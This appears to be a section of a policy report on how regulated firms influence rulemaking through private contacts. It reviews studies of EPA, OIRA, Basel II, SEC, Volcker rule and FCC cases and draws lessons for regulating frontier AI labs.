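Wagner's account of information capture, in which firms bury a rule in technical detail, implies that the imbalance should show in agency files. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for it in 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA did not have to log conversations held before a draft appeared, but it logged many.

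| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the draft, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Rules challenged after the final text | 9 | 4 |

The two sides jointly challenged another seven rules. Industry and the EPA also averaged 86 exchanges per rule in which firms answered formal requests for information. The imbalance was enormous at the start, large in the middle and fairly small at the end, when only about a fifth of the rules were still in dispute.

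The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders, after lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and her colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of these suits. These public interest groups made the EPA write the rules, but mostly left the contents to others. This may have backfired, since an agency in a hurry depends more on whoever already has the data.

The EPA dealt with an average of 22 significant issues between a rule's draft and final versions, and made changes on 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

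These figures are less reliable than they look. In its explanations, the EPA generally doesn't name the industry commenters behind a request, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening and public interest groups for every strengthening. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, and on one measure their agreement score was 0.36, below the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. The study also gives every change equal weight, so a new exemption for a whole industry counts the same as a more flexible way to meet one limit.

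Wagner and her colleagues could count contacts made before the draft but could not measure their effect, because they had no earlier text to compare with the draft. They do quote a company official, interviewed by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who had spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started on its own. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said.

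American agencies sometimes begin with an advance notice, which describes what they are considering and asks for comments before they draft anything. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) compared the advance notices for 19 transport rules with what came next, which was either a draft rule or an announcement that the agency had dropped the idea. Yackee's team then telephoned people who had commented on the notices and asked whether they had also spoken to officials privately. Of the 126 who answered that question, 49 said they had.

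Yackee estimated that people with private contacts had an 82% chance of seeing the rule move in the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for people who had only commented. The gap was wider for rules that the agencies dropped (84% with private contact, 43% without) than for rules they completed (82% with, 64% without). The figures for dropped rules are based on 41 people and seven rules, and she calls them suggestive.

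Her results differ from the air-pollution study's on who had private contacts. Businesses accounted for 31% of those who did. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39%, and others, including campaigners, academics and unions, made up another 31%. Businesses also rated their own influence lowest, at 1.8 on a scale up to 5, compared with 2.8 for government bodies.

The findings differ partly because Wagner and her colleagues counted contacts while Yackee counted participants, so a firm that phones forty times appears forty times in one study and once in the other. Yackee also found her private lobbyists through their written comments, so she would have missed a firm that only used the phone. The advance notice may also matter. Anyone could learn from it that a rule was coming, whereas in the air-pollution cases the EPA sent its letters asking for data to industry, and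 campaigners may not have known that work had begun. If that is the reason, an early public notice is an easy way to widen access. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Meetings at the White House

The White House budget office reviews significant American rules before they become final. Outsiders can request a meeting with the office during the review, and the office must log these meetings publicly. This makes the review a useful test of whether private meetings change rules. The agency has already dealt with the public comments by then, so they are unlikely to be the direct cause of any changes to the text during the review.

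Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 rules that the U.S. Office of Management and Budget reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outsiders had lobbied the office on only 126 of them. For those rules, the researchers used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text the agency submitted with the final text it published. Rules changed more when more groups lobbied and when only business groups lobbied, but the researchers found no such effect for public interest groups.

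OIRA may respond to groups other than business. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) notes that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, and a real effect could easily go undetected in so few. In one of the paper's examples, the Social Security Administration's mandatory scheduling programme became a three-year pilot after the union for administrative law judges lobbied against a rule on how the agency would manage them.

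Attendance is easier to measure than influence. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found in 2011 that 65% of participants in these meetings represented industry and 12% public interest groups. In *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, the group cites Haeder and Yackee's results as further evidence that the reviewing office is biased against regulation. The results can't show this on their own, because the software measured how much a text changed, not whether it became stricter or looser.

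### Why a changed text doesn't show who changed it

Firms may choose to lobby on the rules where they expect to win. Suppose an agency is writing 100 rules and would relax 50 of them whatever anyone said. Firms that talk to its staff have a fair idea which ones these are, so they lobby on 40 of them and on only 10 of the other 50. The agency then relaxes 40 of the 50 rules they lobbied on (80%) and 10 of the 50 they ignored (20%), so lobbying looks very powerful even though it had no effect.

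Haeder and Yackee try to correct for this statistically by first modelling why groups lobby on some rules and not others. They also control for how often the White House had already formally reviewed each rule, since a rule that interests the president may attract both lobbyists and changes. Yackee's transport study is more exposed to this problem, because lobbyists are more likely to call officials who already agree with them, and those officials are more likely to take the call.

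The air-pollution study shows why comment counts can mislead. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But rules with more comments from public interest groups also had more changes in industry's favour, which those groups were surely not asking for. Wagner and her colleagues explain that the two kinds of comment rise together. Some of the first correlation may therefore reflect long or contentious rules, which attract more comments and need more correction.

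Officials may also propose a stricter rule than they want, to leave room for concessions. If the drafters of the rule on stolen model weights want labs to report within five days, they could propose three and then agree to five. Wagner and her colleagues doubt that the EPA did this. Judges review each objection separately and give no credit for compromising with industry overall, so a stricter draft would only give opponents more to attack. But the researchers never saw the EPA's earliest plans and can't rule it out.

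Comparing a draft rule with the final rule may miss a firm's biggest successes. If a lab persuades officials to drop a requirement for outside audits before they publish a draft, no published text will contain the requirement. The lab will then have less to complain about in its comments, and a researcher comparing the two versions will conclude that the lab had little influence. Yackee's use of advance notices solves this problem only for ideas that an agency was willing to announce.

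These studies count removing a requirement as weakening a rule, even if the requirement produced nothing but false alarms, so they don't show whether the change was bad. An EPA official told Coglianese that the agency brought industry in early because it would otherwise write ridiculous rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

Another of Haeder and Yackee's examples shows how hard it can be to judge such changes. The US Food and Drug Administration was withdrawing permission to use ozone-depleting substances in certain medicines. In a document submitted during the White House review, lobbyists asked for more time for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year. That delayed an environmental benefit but gave patients more time to switch.

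To judge a change, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the firms or the campaigners. For the air-pollution rules, Congress had required limits for existing plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. Six of the 90 rules reached a court judgment, and environmental groups won at least part of their case in five. The groups presumably sued over the worst rules, so these judgments are weak evidence about the other 84. But they are better evidence of harm than the count of weakening changes, because judges compared the rules with the law. Most of what AI regulators do has no comparable standard. A duty to mitigate systemic risk, for example, doesn't give courts a benchmark based on what the best labs achieve.

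### Does it pay to be early?

Most of the evidence suggests that contact before the draft influences rules more than comments afterwards, although none of these studies measured the same firm's influence before and after the draft on the same rules. The EPA took about four years to prepare a draft and about a year and a half to turn it into a final rule, and industry made more than twice as many informal contacts before the draft as it submitted comments afterwards. Yackee's respondents with private contacts did better than those without, even after she accounted for whether they thought their written comments had influenced the agency. Industry lawyers also advise clients to get involved before the draft, when officials most want reliable technical information.

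But rules can still change after they are final. The EPA revised 70% of the air-pollution rules at least once, and most of the revisions involved no public comment. Lawsuit settlements are even more private. Coglianese described a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of whom went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won points in the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, which then undercut what they had won. A public interest group that could afford to take part in only one stage would face a difficult choice, because it could probably change the most at the draft stage but would still need to defend those changes later.

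Business outnumbered the other side at most of the stages where researchers counted both. The presence of an opponent also seems to matter, since White House reviews changed rules more when business lobbied alone. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for giving a third party a place in negotiations.

These findings may not fully apply to AI. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air-pollution rules, and those 12 drew an average of 9.7 comments from public interest groups, compared with 1.4 for the rest. Most of the coverage came after the comment period had closed, so it can't have caused much of the difference. Frontier AI gets far more attention than pollution sources such as coke ovens, which should bring in more critics. On the other hand, the EPA could hire contractors who understood pollution control, which gave it more than 20 background studies per rule. Regulators would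 find that harder to do for frontier models.

### Public comments on AI

Tran and her colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal AI initiatives and counted the sources each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited comparatively few sources. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

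Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. The researchers conclude that there is little sign of firms using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information.

That conclusion is reasonable for published evidence, but labs' advantage comes mostly from unpublished information. A lab that describes its own unreleased test results cites nothing, so it would look uninformed on this measure. The study also can't test influence, because many of the initiatives haven't led to a regulation. Its clearest lesson for officials is that universities and civil society groups are supplying more publicly checkable evidence than the companies are.

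In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared what governments did with the comments from three consultations. An American one on AI models whose weights are public received 326 comments, a Colombian one on a national plan for ethical AI received 73, and an Australian one on responsible AI received 510. Firms were a minority of commenters in all three. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, and academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones.

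Aaronson and Moreno rate none of the three governments as responsive. Colombia is the strongest example. Its science ministry consulted the public for just over a week and published the final plan six days later, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told the researchers that it had used the contributions to refine the plan. But it had talked to academics, industry leaders and others before the public saw a draft, so the important conversations had probably already taken place.

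The verdict on Australia seems harsh. The government published a long response, set up a temporary expert group that submissions had asked for, and acknowledged suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno judge responsiveness mostly by what each government published about its use of the comments. This method underrates a government that changes course without saying so, and it can't detect when a government takes credit for changes it had already planned. None of the three consultations was about the text of a binding rule.

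The best evidence so far on private influence over AI policy comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how the industry affects American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These informed opinions describe what firms try to do but don't establish how often they succeed.

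Existing methods are also worst at detecting agenda-setting. Tran and her colleagues included only initiatives that had produced some government response, such as a report or guidance. This suited their question but left out ideas that officials floated and then abandoned. Private contact seemed to matter most in Yackee's seven abandoned transport rules, and nobody appears to have made a similar list for AI.

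## What happened when financial firms helped to write and apply their rules?

Financial firms have talked privately to their regulators for much longer than AI labs have. Some of the firms' loans have gone bad and some of the firms have failed, so researchers can compare what the firms told officials with what happened afterwards.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at risk. It absorbs losses before depositors or the state have to pay, but banks like to hold little of it, because borrowed money is usually cheaper. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Basel set the first international minimum. Each kind of asset had a risk weight, meaning the share of its value that counted towards a total, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of that total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100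 million needed €8 million of capital, however risky the borrower was. A bank could charge a riskier borrower more interest without needing more capital.

The committee wanted its second agreement, Basel II, to tie capital requirements more closely to risk, and banks held most of the records it needed to do that. It published successive drafts and asked banks to calculate how each would affect them. In May 2003, the Basel Committee reported that more than 350 banks in 43 countries had taken part in the third of these impact studies. According to *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*, the study led the committee to lower the risk weight on home mortgages to 35%, ease the treatment of some overdue loans, and add another way of calculating capital for operational risk (losses from errors, fraud and breakdowns).

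Banks also used the process to argue about the overall level of capital. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber's *Quantitative Impact Study 3 Technical Guidance* (2002), a comment on behalf of all Austrian banks, asked that requirements not rise overall. Finextra's *Data quality key to Basel benefits* reported that, according to the study, the largest banks using the most advanced methods would need less capital than before. It also reported that regulators had complained about the poor records banks supplied, so regulators knew about the weak data four years before the system started in Germany.

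Under the new system, a bank with approved models could estimate its own risks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies how this worked in Germany from 2007. The bank first estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts the estimate into a risk weight, which is lower for safer borrowers. The bank multiplies the loan by the weight and must hold capital equal to 8% of the result. A €100 million loan with a weight of 60%, which is close to the German average under the formula, counts as €60 million and needs €4.8 million of capital. If the bank lowers its estimate for a typical borrower by 22%, the requirement falls by about 12.5%, to €4.2 million, even though the loan is just as risky as before.

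Banks had to prepare early, because supervisors approved a model only after a bank had used it internally for at least three years. RMA, an American association of risk managers, told the committee that the reform process itself had encouraged better risk management. RMA was speaking for the industry, but the three-year condition makes its claim believable. The work was so expensive that only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample applied, though these 45 made about half of the loans. To compensate such banks for the cost, the committee had set the formula to require slightly less capital from them on average.

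The best evidence on how honestly banks used their models comes from firms that borrowed from two banks at once. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so in a given year one bank's loan to a firm might already be under the new system while another bank's loan to the same firm was waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Behn and his colleagues found that the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on those loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was no smaller.

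The next table shows how much capital banks needed for every €100 million of unsecured loans under the new system, and how much they would have needed if they had used the default rates that followed.

| Borrowers, by the bank's estimate | With the bank's estimates | With actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Safest group | €1.9m | €6.1m |
| Second group | €3.9m | €7.8m |
| Third group | €6.7m | €9.4m |
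| Riskiest group | €13.5m | €14.3m |

Across all these loans, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Most of the gap was in the safest group, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty.

Some of this may have been unintentional. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is most optimistic can offer the best terms, so it wins the loan and its estimate goes into the records. Behn and his colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the problem. They don't accuse the banks of fraud and say that they have no evidence of regulatory capture. The supervisors may have been unable to detect the bias. They had hundreds of models to check, usually one at a time, and didn't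 receive the interest rates. Lowering the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched over would have attracted attention, but banks didn't do that, and the bias appeared mostly in new loans.

Underreported risk was also statistically hard to detect. Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers, each with a true default risk of 0.38%, but reports a risk of 0.28%. The supervisor would expect 1.4 defaults a year when the true average is 1.9, a difference too small to identify from a single year's defaults.

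Crawford and Sobel's theory of biased advice assumes a regulator who discounts what an interested adviser says. The Basel formula instead converted whatever number an approved model produced into a capital requirement, so knowing that banks wanted low numbers made no difference unless regulators rejected the model.

The largest banks gained from lower capital requirements and then from higher lending, which rose by about 9% relative to banks that had stayed on the old system. In 2017 the committee agreed on tighter limits, including a minimum default estimate and an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from cutting its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Banks had opposed the floor. The IIF, a lobby group for large international banks, called the combination of limits excessive and planned to run its own impact study alongside the committee's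 (IIF 2016). The European Central Bank also began reviewing banks' models, a process that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

Behn and his colleagues didn't assess whether Basel II was better or worse than the system it replaced. Extra lending has benefits, and capital may have reflected differences between borrowers better than before, even though it was too low overall. But their findings are a strong argument against letting a firm's own estimate set its obligations with no lower limit.

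### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

Until 2004 no American agency supervised the largest investment banks as whole groups. The SEC regulated their brokerage companies but not the parent companies or many of the other subsidiaries. That year it offered to let the brokerage companies calculate their capital with mathematical models instead of the standard rule, which usually meant they needed less. In return, each parent company would report regularly to the SEC, keep a capital ratio of at least 10% under the Basel standards, hold enough cash to survive a year without unsecured borrowing, and let the SEC inspect the whole group.

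Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined the programme. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), they did so partly for the capital treatment and partly because the European Union was going to restrict American firms that had no supervisor for the whole group. The SEC did not require firms to join, but those that stayed out would have faced restrictions in Europe.

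The SEC learned a great deal from its frequent meetings with the firms and from their financial reports, including about problems that investors couldn't see. Its staff knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage securities had grown beyond the firm's internal limits and that the firm had borrowed heavily, with assets about 33 times its capital. They also knew that the team checking its mortgage risks was persistently understaffed, sometimes lacked expertise, and sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about its independence.

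The inspector general's auditors found that the staff did little with this knowledge. The staff didn't make Bear Stearns reduce its mortgages or borrowing, and the auditors found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008. The firm collapsed that month while meeting all the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The SEC had approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them. It had also let the firms' internal auditors check the risk controls, although its own rule assigned that work to outside auditors. About 13 people monitored the firms, in teams of three, and another seven inspected them.

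The old rule capped a broker's borrowing at 15 times its net capital, but a broker could choose a different test that had no such cap. The new programme therefore didn't abolish a cap that every broker had to follow, but the auditors complained that it didn't add one.

The SEC's inspector general did not claim that the agency's failures caused the collapse, and officials rejected five of the 26 recommendations. Neither the SEC nor the firms seem to have noticed a gap in the requirements, which were based on the assumption that a firm with high-quality collateral could always borrow against it, perhaps on worse terms. In March 2008 lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns at all, even against such collateral. The Basel standards relied on the same assumption, so a stricter supervisor using the same test would probably have passed the firm too.

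The SEC ended the programme in September 2008. By then Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the two survivors were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave at any time, which he believed had weakened the programme from the start.

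Cox was partly right. The auditors' outside expert thought the staff had behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital from a firm above the 10% line. But Cox's explanation also moved the blame from his agency to the law. Firms' freedom to leave doesn't explain why staff approved them before inspecting them properly or failed to follow up on problems they had found. Compulsory supervision didn't guarantee a better result either. Citigroup, which could not opt out of Federal Reserve supervision, needed a government rescue two months later.

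### Who met the drafters of the Volcker rule

The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, bans banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) and restricts their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left five agencies to work out the details. The hardest part was telling a bank's own bets from its services to customers. A bank that buys bonds from a pension fund before it has found another buyer is making a market, which the law allows. But if the price rises in the meantime, the bank also profits, and the trade looks just like a bet. Officials needed traders to explain how to tell the difference, though every trader had an interest in the answer.

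Agencies usually publish few records of the conversations they have before they release a draft rule, but the Dodd-Frank agencies published theirs. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, by the legal scholar Krawiec, uses these records to count who met officials about the rule between the law's signing in July 2010 and the draft's release in October 2011.

| Who met the agencies | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
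| Banks, asset managers, insurers and other financial firms | 351 | 78% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 8% |
| Industry associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7% |
| Campaigners, unions and research groups | 19 | 4% |
| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staff | 12 | 3% |

JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, nearly as many as everyone in the last two rows together. The table counts each organisation separately, so a session with many participants appears many times, which exaggerates the total for both sides. For example, four of the SEC's five meetings with unions and campaigners were a single session, but the chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chair with only two of her senior staff present.

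The public took part by writing letters. A council of regulators received about 8,000 letters before the draft, but 91% were copies of one form letter in favour of a strict rule. Most of the other letters from individuals were short and angry and did not help officials with the definitions.

Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that businesses with different interests could check one another. Krawiec looked for such checks and didn't find them. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict ban, but they lobbied to protect banks' investments in hedge funds. The big institutional investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part.

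Some banks complied early with the easy part of the ban on proprietary trading. Goldman Sachs, for example, began closing a well-known proprietary trading desk in 2010, before regulators had drafted the rule. Closing separate desks like these cost banks little because they brought in a fairly small share of revenue. The argument continued over trades that could pass as serving customers.

Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule* continues the count of meetings up to the final text of December 2013. The agencies held another 947 meetings, and campaigners' share rose to about 11%. Academics and foreign governments also took part. Nearly a third of the comment letters discussed the exemption for market making. Some relied on a study of the rule's costs that an industry association had commissioned from a Stanford economist, while others disputed it. This was an improvement on the first stage because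 the industry's evidence was now public and its opponents could answer it.

The final rule kept the ban on proprietary trading and the limit on fund investments, which *Gaming the System* gives as 3% of a bank's capital. It also kept the exemptions for market making, hedging and trading in government bonds. Congress had written those exemptions into the law, so the agencies couldn't have removed them, and the lobbying was about how wide they should be.

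Supporters of a strict Volcker Rule were fairly pleased with the outcome. Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013) counted at least 111 meetings between the five most active banks and three agencies, compared with 12 for the leading reform group. But The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, which sided with the reformers, argued that the reformers had made a real difference even though banks vastly outnumbered them, and that the rule would improve banking if agencies enforced it.

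Krawiec's counts, like those for the air-pollution rules, measure contact, not influence. A ratio of more than 13 to 1 before the draft didn't produce a rule that reformers hated, but nobody knows what the draft would have contained without the meetings. Banks also won more time later, when the Federal Reserve let them keep some older fund investments until 2017. The House of Representatives voted to extend that to 2019.

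### No-action letters, resident examiners and sandboxes

Most contact between financial firms and regulators takes place after the rules are final. No-action letters are the most formal kind, and they are useful when two sets of rules conflict. In 2018 new European rules began requiring many investment managers to pay for research separately from trading, but an American broker who accepted such payments would normally have had to register as an investment adviser. Before the rules took effect, the brokers' trade association asked SEC staff for relief, and the staff promised not to recommend enforcement action against brokers who accepted the payments without registering. The promise was temporary. The staff extended it once and let it lapse in 2023.

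That gave the market time to adjust and let officials watch the arrangement for several years before deciding on its future. The drawback is that staff can decide based on the applicant's account alone. The Depository Trust Company's 2025 letter reduces this problem by including limits and an expiry date, after which the company would have to make its case again.

Bank supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks, where they see internal documents and talk to managers regularly. Beim (2014), a finance professor, told the Senate that the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited him in 2009 to study what its supervisors had missed before the crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes his report's finding that supervisors showed "excessive deference" to banks, and as a result looked for problems less aggressively and followed up less forcefully.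 One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

Beim's interviews partly support blaming the placement of examiners' desks inside the banks, but much of the trouble was at the Fed itself. Examiners relied on good relations with bankers to get information, and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners found it demoralising when banks complained about them and their own managers gave them little support. Some of those interviewed also blamed a lack of seniority and training. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) describes layers of internal vetting that watered down findings, and examiners who were afraid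 to contradict their superiors.

Moving the examiners out of the banks would not have solved those problems, and it would have deprived the Fed of information. Beim's evidence is limited because he relied on interviews and had no comparison group of examiners based elsewhere. Still, the people he interviewed had little to gain from criticising their employer. The complaints also continued. At a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a speaker worried after new reports from former employees that the New York Fed was back to "business as usual".

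In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox for new firms, where they can test a product on a limited number of real customers, for a limited time, under the regulator's supervision. A firm finds out how the rules apply to its product before it pays for a full launch, and officials see the product in use before they have to decide on general rules.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. The researchers think that a place in the sandbox gave investors better information about a firm and reduced the cost and uncertainty of regulation. This benefit tells us very little about safety, because investors care whether a firm will make money and stay out of legal trouble,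 and a product can satisfy them while harming customers. Officials also choose which firms get in, so some of the gain may reflect their skill at picking promising firms, although the researchers tried to correct for this. A test of safety would compare customers' losses or complaints at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside.

### The case for letting firms in

The strongest defence of these arrangements is that the alternatives were also bad. Basel I needed far less private information from banks and gave them a reason to make riskier loans. If regulators had written the market-making exemption without talking to traders, they might have stopped banks from serving their customers, or drawn a line that traders could easily get around. The SEC's staff knew more about Bear Stearns's mortgage risks than almost anyone outside the firm, and the SEC's auditors thought that the public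 could have used some of that information. But when the SEC asked the firm in September 2007 about its exposure to risky mortgages, it allowed the firm to delay its answer until the end of January, and officials finished reviewing the answer after the firm had collapsed.

This defence is convincing about access to information, but less so about giving firms influence over the decisions based on it. At the SEC and the New York Fed, officials often knew enough to ask for changes but didn't insist on them. In Germany, supervisors had access to the models but lacked the interest rates that would have shown them where to look. More consultation wouldn't have fixed either problem, because the SEC needed the will to act and clear authority over capital, and the German supervisors needed data that the banks had no reason to volunteer.

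### How far the cases carry over to AI

Basel II is the closest parallel for any rule under which a lab's own tests determine how strict its safeguards must be. Banks had an incentive to report low default risk, and a lab that expects expensive duties above a certain test score has the same incentive to score low. Without cheating, it can stop looking for better ways to draw out a dangerous ability once the score is comfortably low, much as banks may have left unfavourable but hard-to-check information out of their estimates.

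Risk estimates are harder to check in AI than in banking. Borrowers default every year, so bank supervisors could eventually compare thousands of estimates with results. If a lab puts the chance of a catastrophic misuse at one in a thousand, a few years without one can't prove it wrong. Officials can still copy the German comparison by having two teams test the same model, one with a stake in the score and one without. They can also copy the output floor by requiring some protections for every model above a certain size, whatever its tests show. Protecting model weights from theft would suit this kind of minimum, because the need for it depends less on any single test.

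The SEC's programme is most relevant to American labs, which can still decline much of the federal government's oversight. Supervision failed even though the investment banks had two good reasons to stay in the programme, lower capital requirements and access to Europe. A voluntary scheme for AI would therefore need both an incentive to join and written conditions that trigger action, such as an agreed response when a lab exceeds its own risk limits. Otherwise officials would have to start an argument each time. The European AI Office can compel labs to cooperate, so its main danger is closer to the one that Beim described, in which officials are reluctant to use their authority. People now compare evaluators working inside AI labs with resident bank examiners, but examiners work for an agency that can give a bank orders.

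Krawiec's method could easily be applied to AI if regulators published records of their meetings, and those records may show more disagreement among firms. For instance, a strict rule against the theft of model weights would barely affect a developer that gives its weights away, but one that keeps them secret would have to pay to protect them. Officials who hear from both will learn more than the Volcker agencies learned from banks and hedge funds that made the same request.

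A sandbox depends on being able to end the trial. A payment company can refund a few hundred customers and close its app. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can similarly restrict it to a few customers and switch it off. But a lab can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a small trial is useful only before publication.

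## What does telecommunications show about unofficial rules and joint testing?

Krawiec could count the Volcker rule meetings because the agencies had disclosed them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio, television and cable services, requires companies to disclose their meetings with it. Telecommunications has also had guidance that a regulator turned out to have no power to enforce, a technical standard that companies wrote to meet their own legal duty, and a laboratory where a Chinese supplier paid for British checks on its products.

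### Private meetings with public summaries

In the 1970s the FCC wrote rules for pay television on cable while its officials held unrecorded talks with interested companies. The broadcaster HBO sued, and when the court asked for a list of the contacts, the FCC's list ran to 60 pages. The judges struck the rules down in 1977. According to the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011), the judges accepted informal contacts as the "bread and butter" of administration, but found it intolerable that there might be one record for the public and another for "those in the know." The FCC then began to require disclosure of such contacts.

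Suppose a company's lawyer meets an FCC commissioner on a Tuesday to discuss a draft rule. Under the current *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* in the eCFR, the lawyer must file a memorandum by the end of Thursday. It must list the participants and summarise the data and arguments, generally in more than a sentence or two. Any slides also go into the public file, though the company can ask to black out confidential parts. The officials who attended get a copy and can request corrections. Lobbying generally has to stop about a week before a public vote, once the FCC releases the agenda.

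Outsiders can therefore follow the lobbying as it happens. In April 2024 the FCC was about to vote on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or favour particular traffic. Communications Daily's *No Major Changes Expected in Net Neutrality Order; Lobbying Focuses on Democrats* (2024) counted 89 filings in seven weeks. The chairwoman's office had held 39 meetings and calls, while the two commissioners certain to vote no had held 18 and 15. Anyone who disagreed with a lobbyist's argument could read the summary and answer it before the vote.

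In *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Tiller (2000) used the filings to study how companies lobby, analysing 823 contacts on 101 issues from the winter of 1997–98. Regulators and a telecommunications lawyer rated each issue on factors including how far companies' interests overlapped and how many secrets a company would have to reveal. Large companies tended to lobby through trade associations when they wanted the same thing, and separately when competitors in the association might learn their secrets. Both large and small companies lobbied less when secrets were at risk, though the evidence was weaker for the large ones.

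If AI labs behave the same way, officials who hear from them mostly through an industry association will learn what the labs agree on but miss what only one lab knows. Officials would probably learn more from separate meetings, as long as the labs trusted them to keep the blacked-out parts secret.

De Figueiredo and Tiller didn't test whether the lobbying worked. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) studied 48 FCC rules and found that changes made at commenters' request reduced regulation about twice as often as they increased it. But companies frequently disagreed with each other, unlike in the air-pollution rules, and the FCC often looked for a compromise. Small groups sometimes won too. Campaigners for low-power community radio beat the big broadcasters on most disputed points, and their own private meetings with officials contributed to a later rule in their favour.

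A public record of meetings doesn't give everyone the same chance to hold them. *FCC Should Take Steps to Ensure Equal Access to Rulemaking Information* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew on interviews with 12 regular participants in FCC rulemaking. Nine said that FCC staff told them about coming votes well before the public agenda appeared, which FCC rules forbid. Staff circulated the list of votes about three weeks ahead, and the agenda came out one week ahead, when lobbying had to stop. People with early notice therefore had about two weeks to lobby at the best time, while those who relied on the agenda, mostly consumer and public interest groups, had none. Some filings about private meetings were also useless, including one that didn't identify the organisation or the subject. Until 2011, companies had to file only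 if they presented something new. The FCC then required a filing for every private presentation and authorised fines.

The largest remaining gap is at the start of a rulemaking, because the disclosure rule applies only once the FCC has released a proposal. Under the eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings*, nobody has to disclose a private conversation about a petition for a new rule, an open inquiry or a request for a policy statement. Wagner, West and their co-authors found that only 9% of the communications on file came before the proposal, but they warn that the early record is probably incomplete. Yackee's transport study suggests that these early conversations can matter a great deal.

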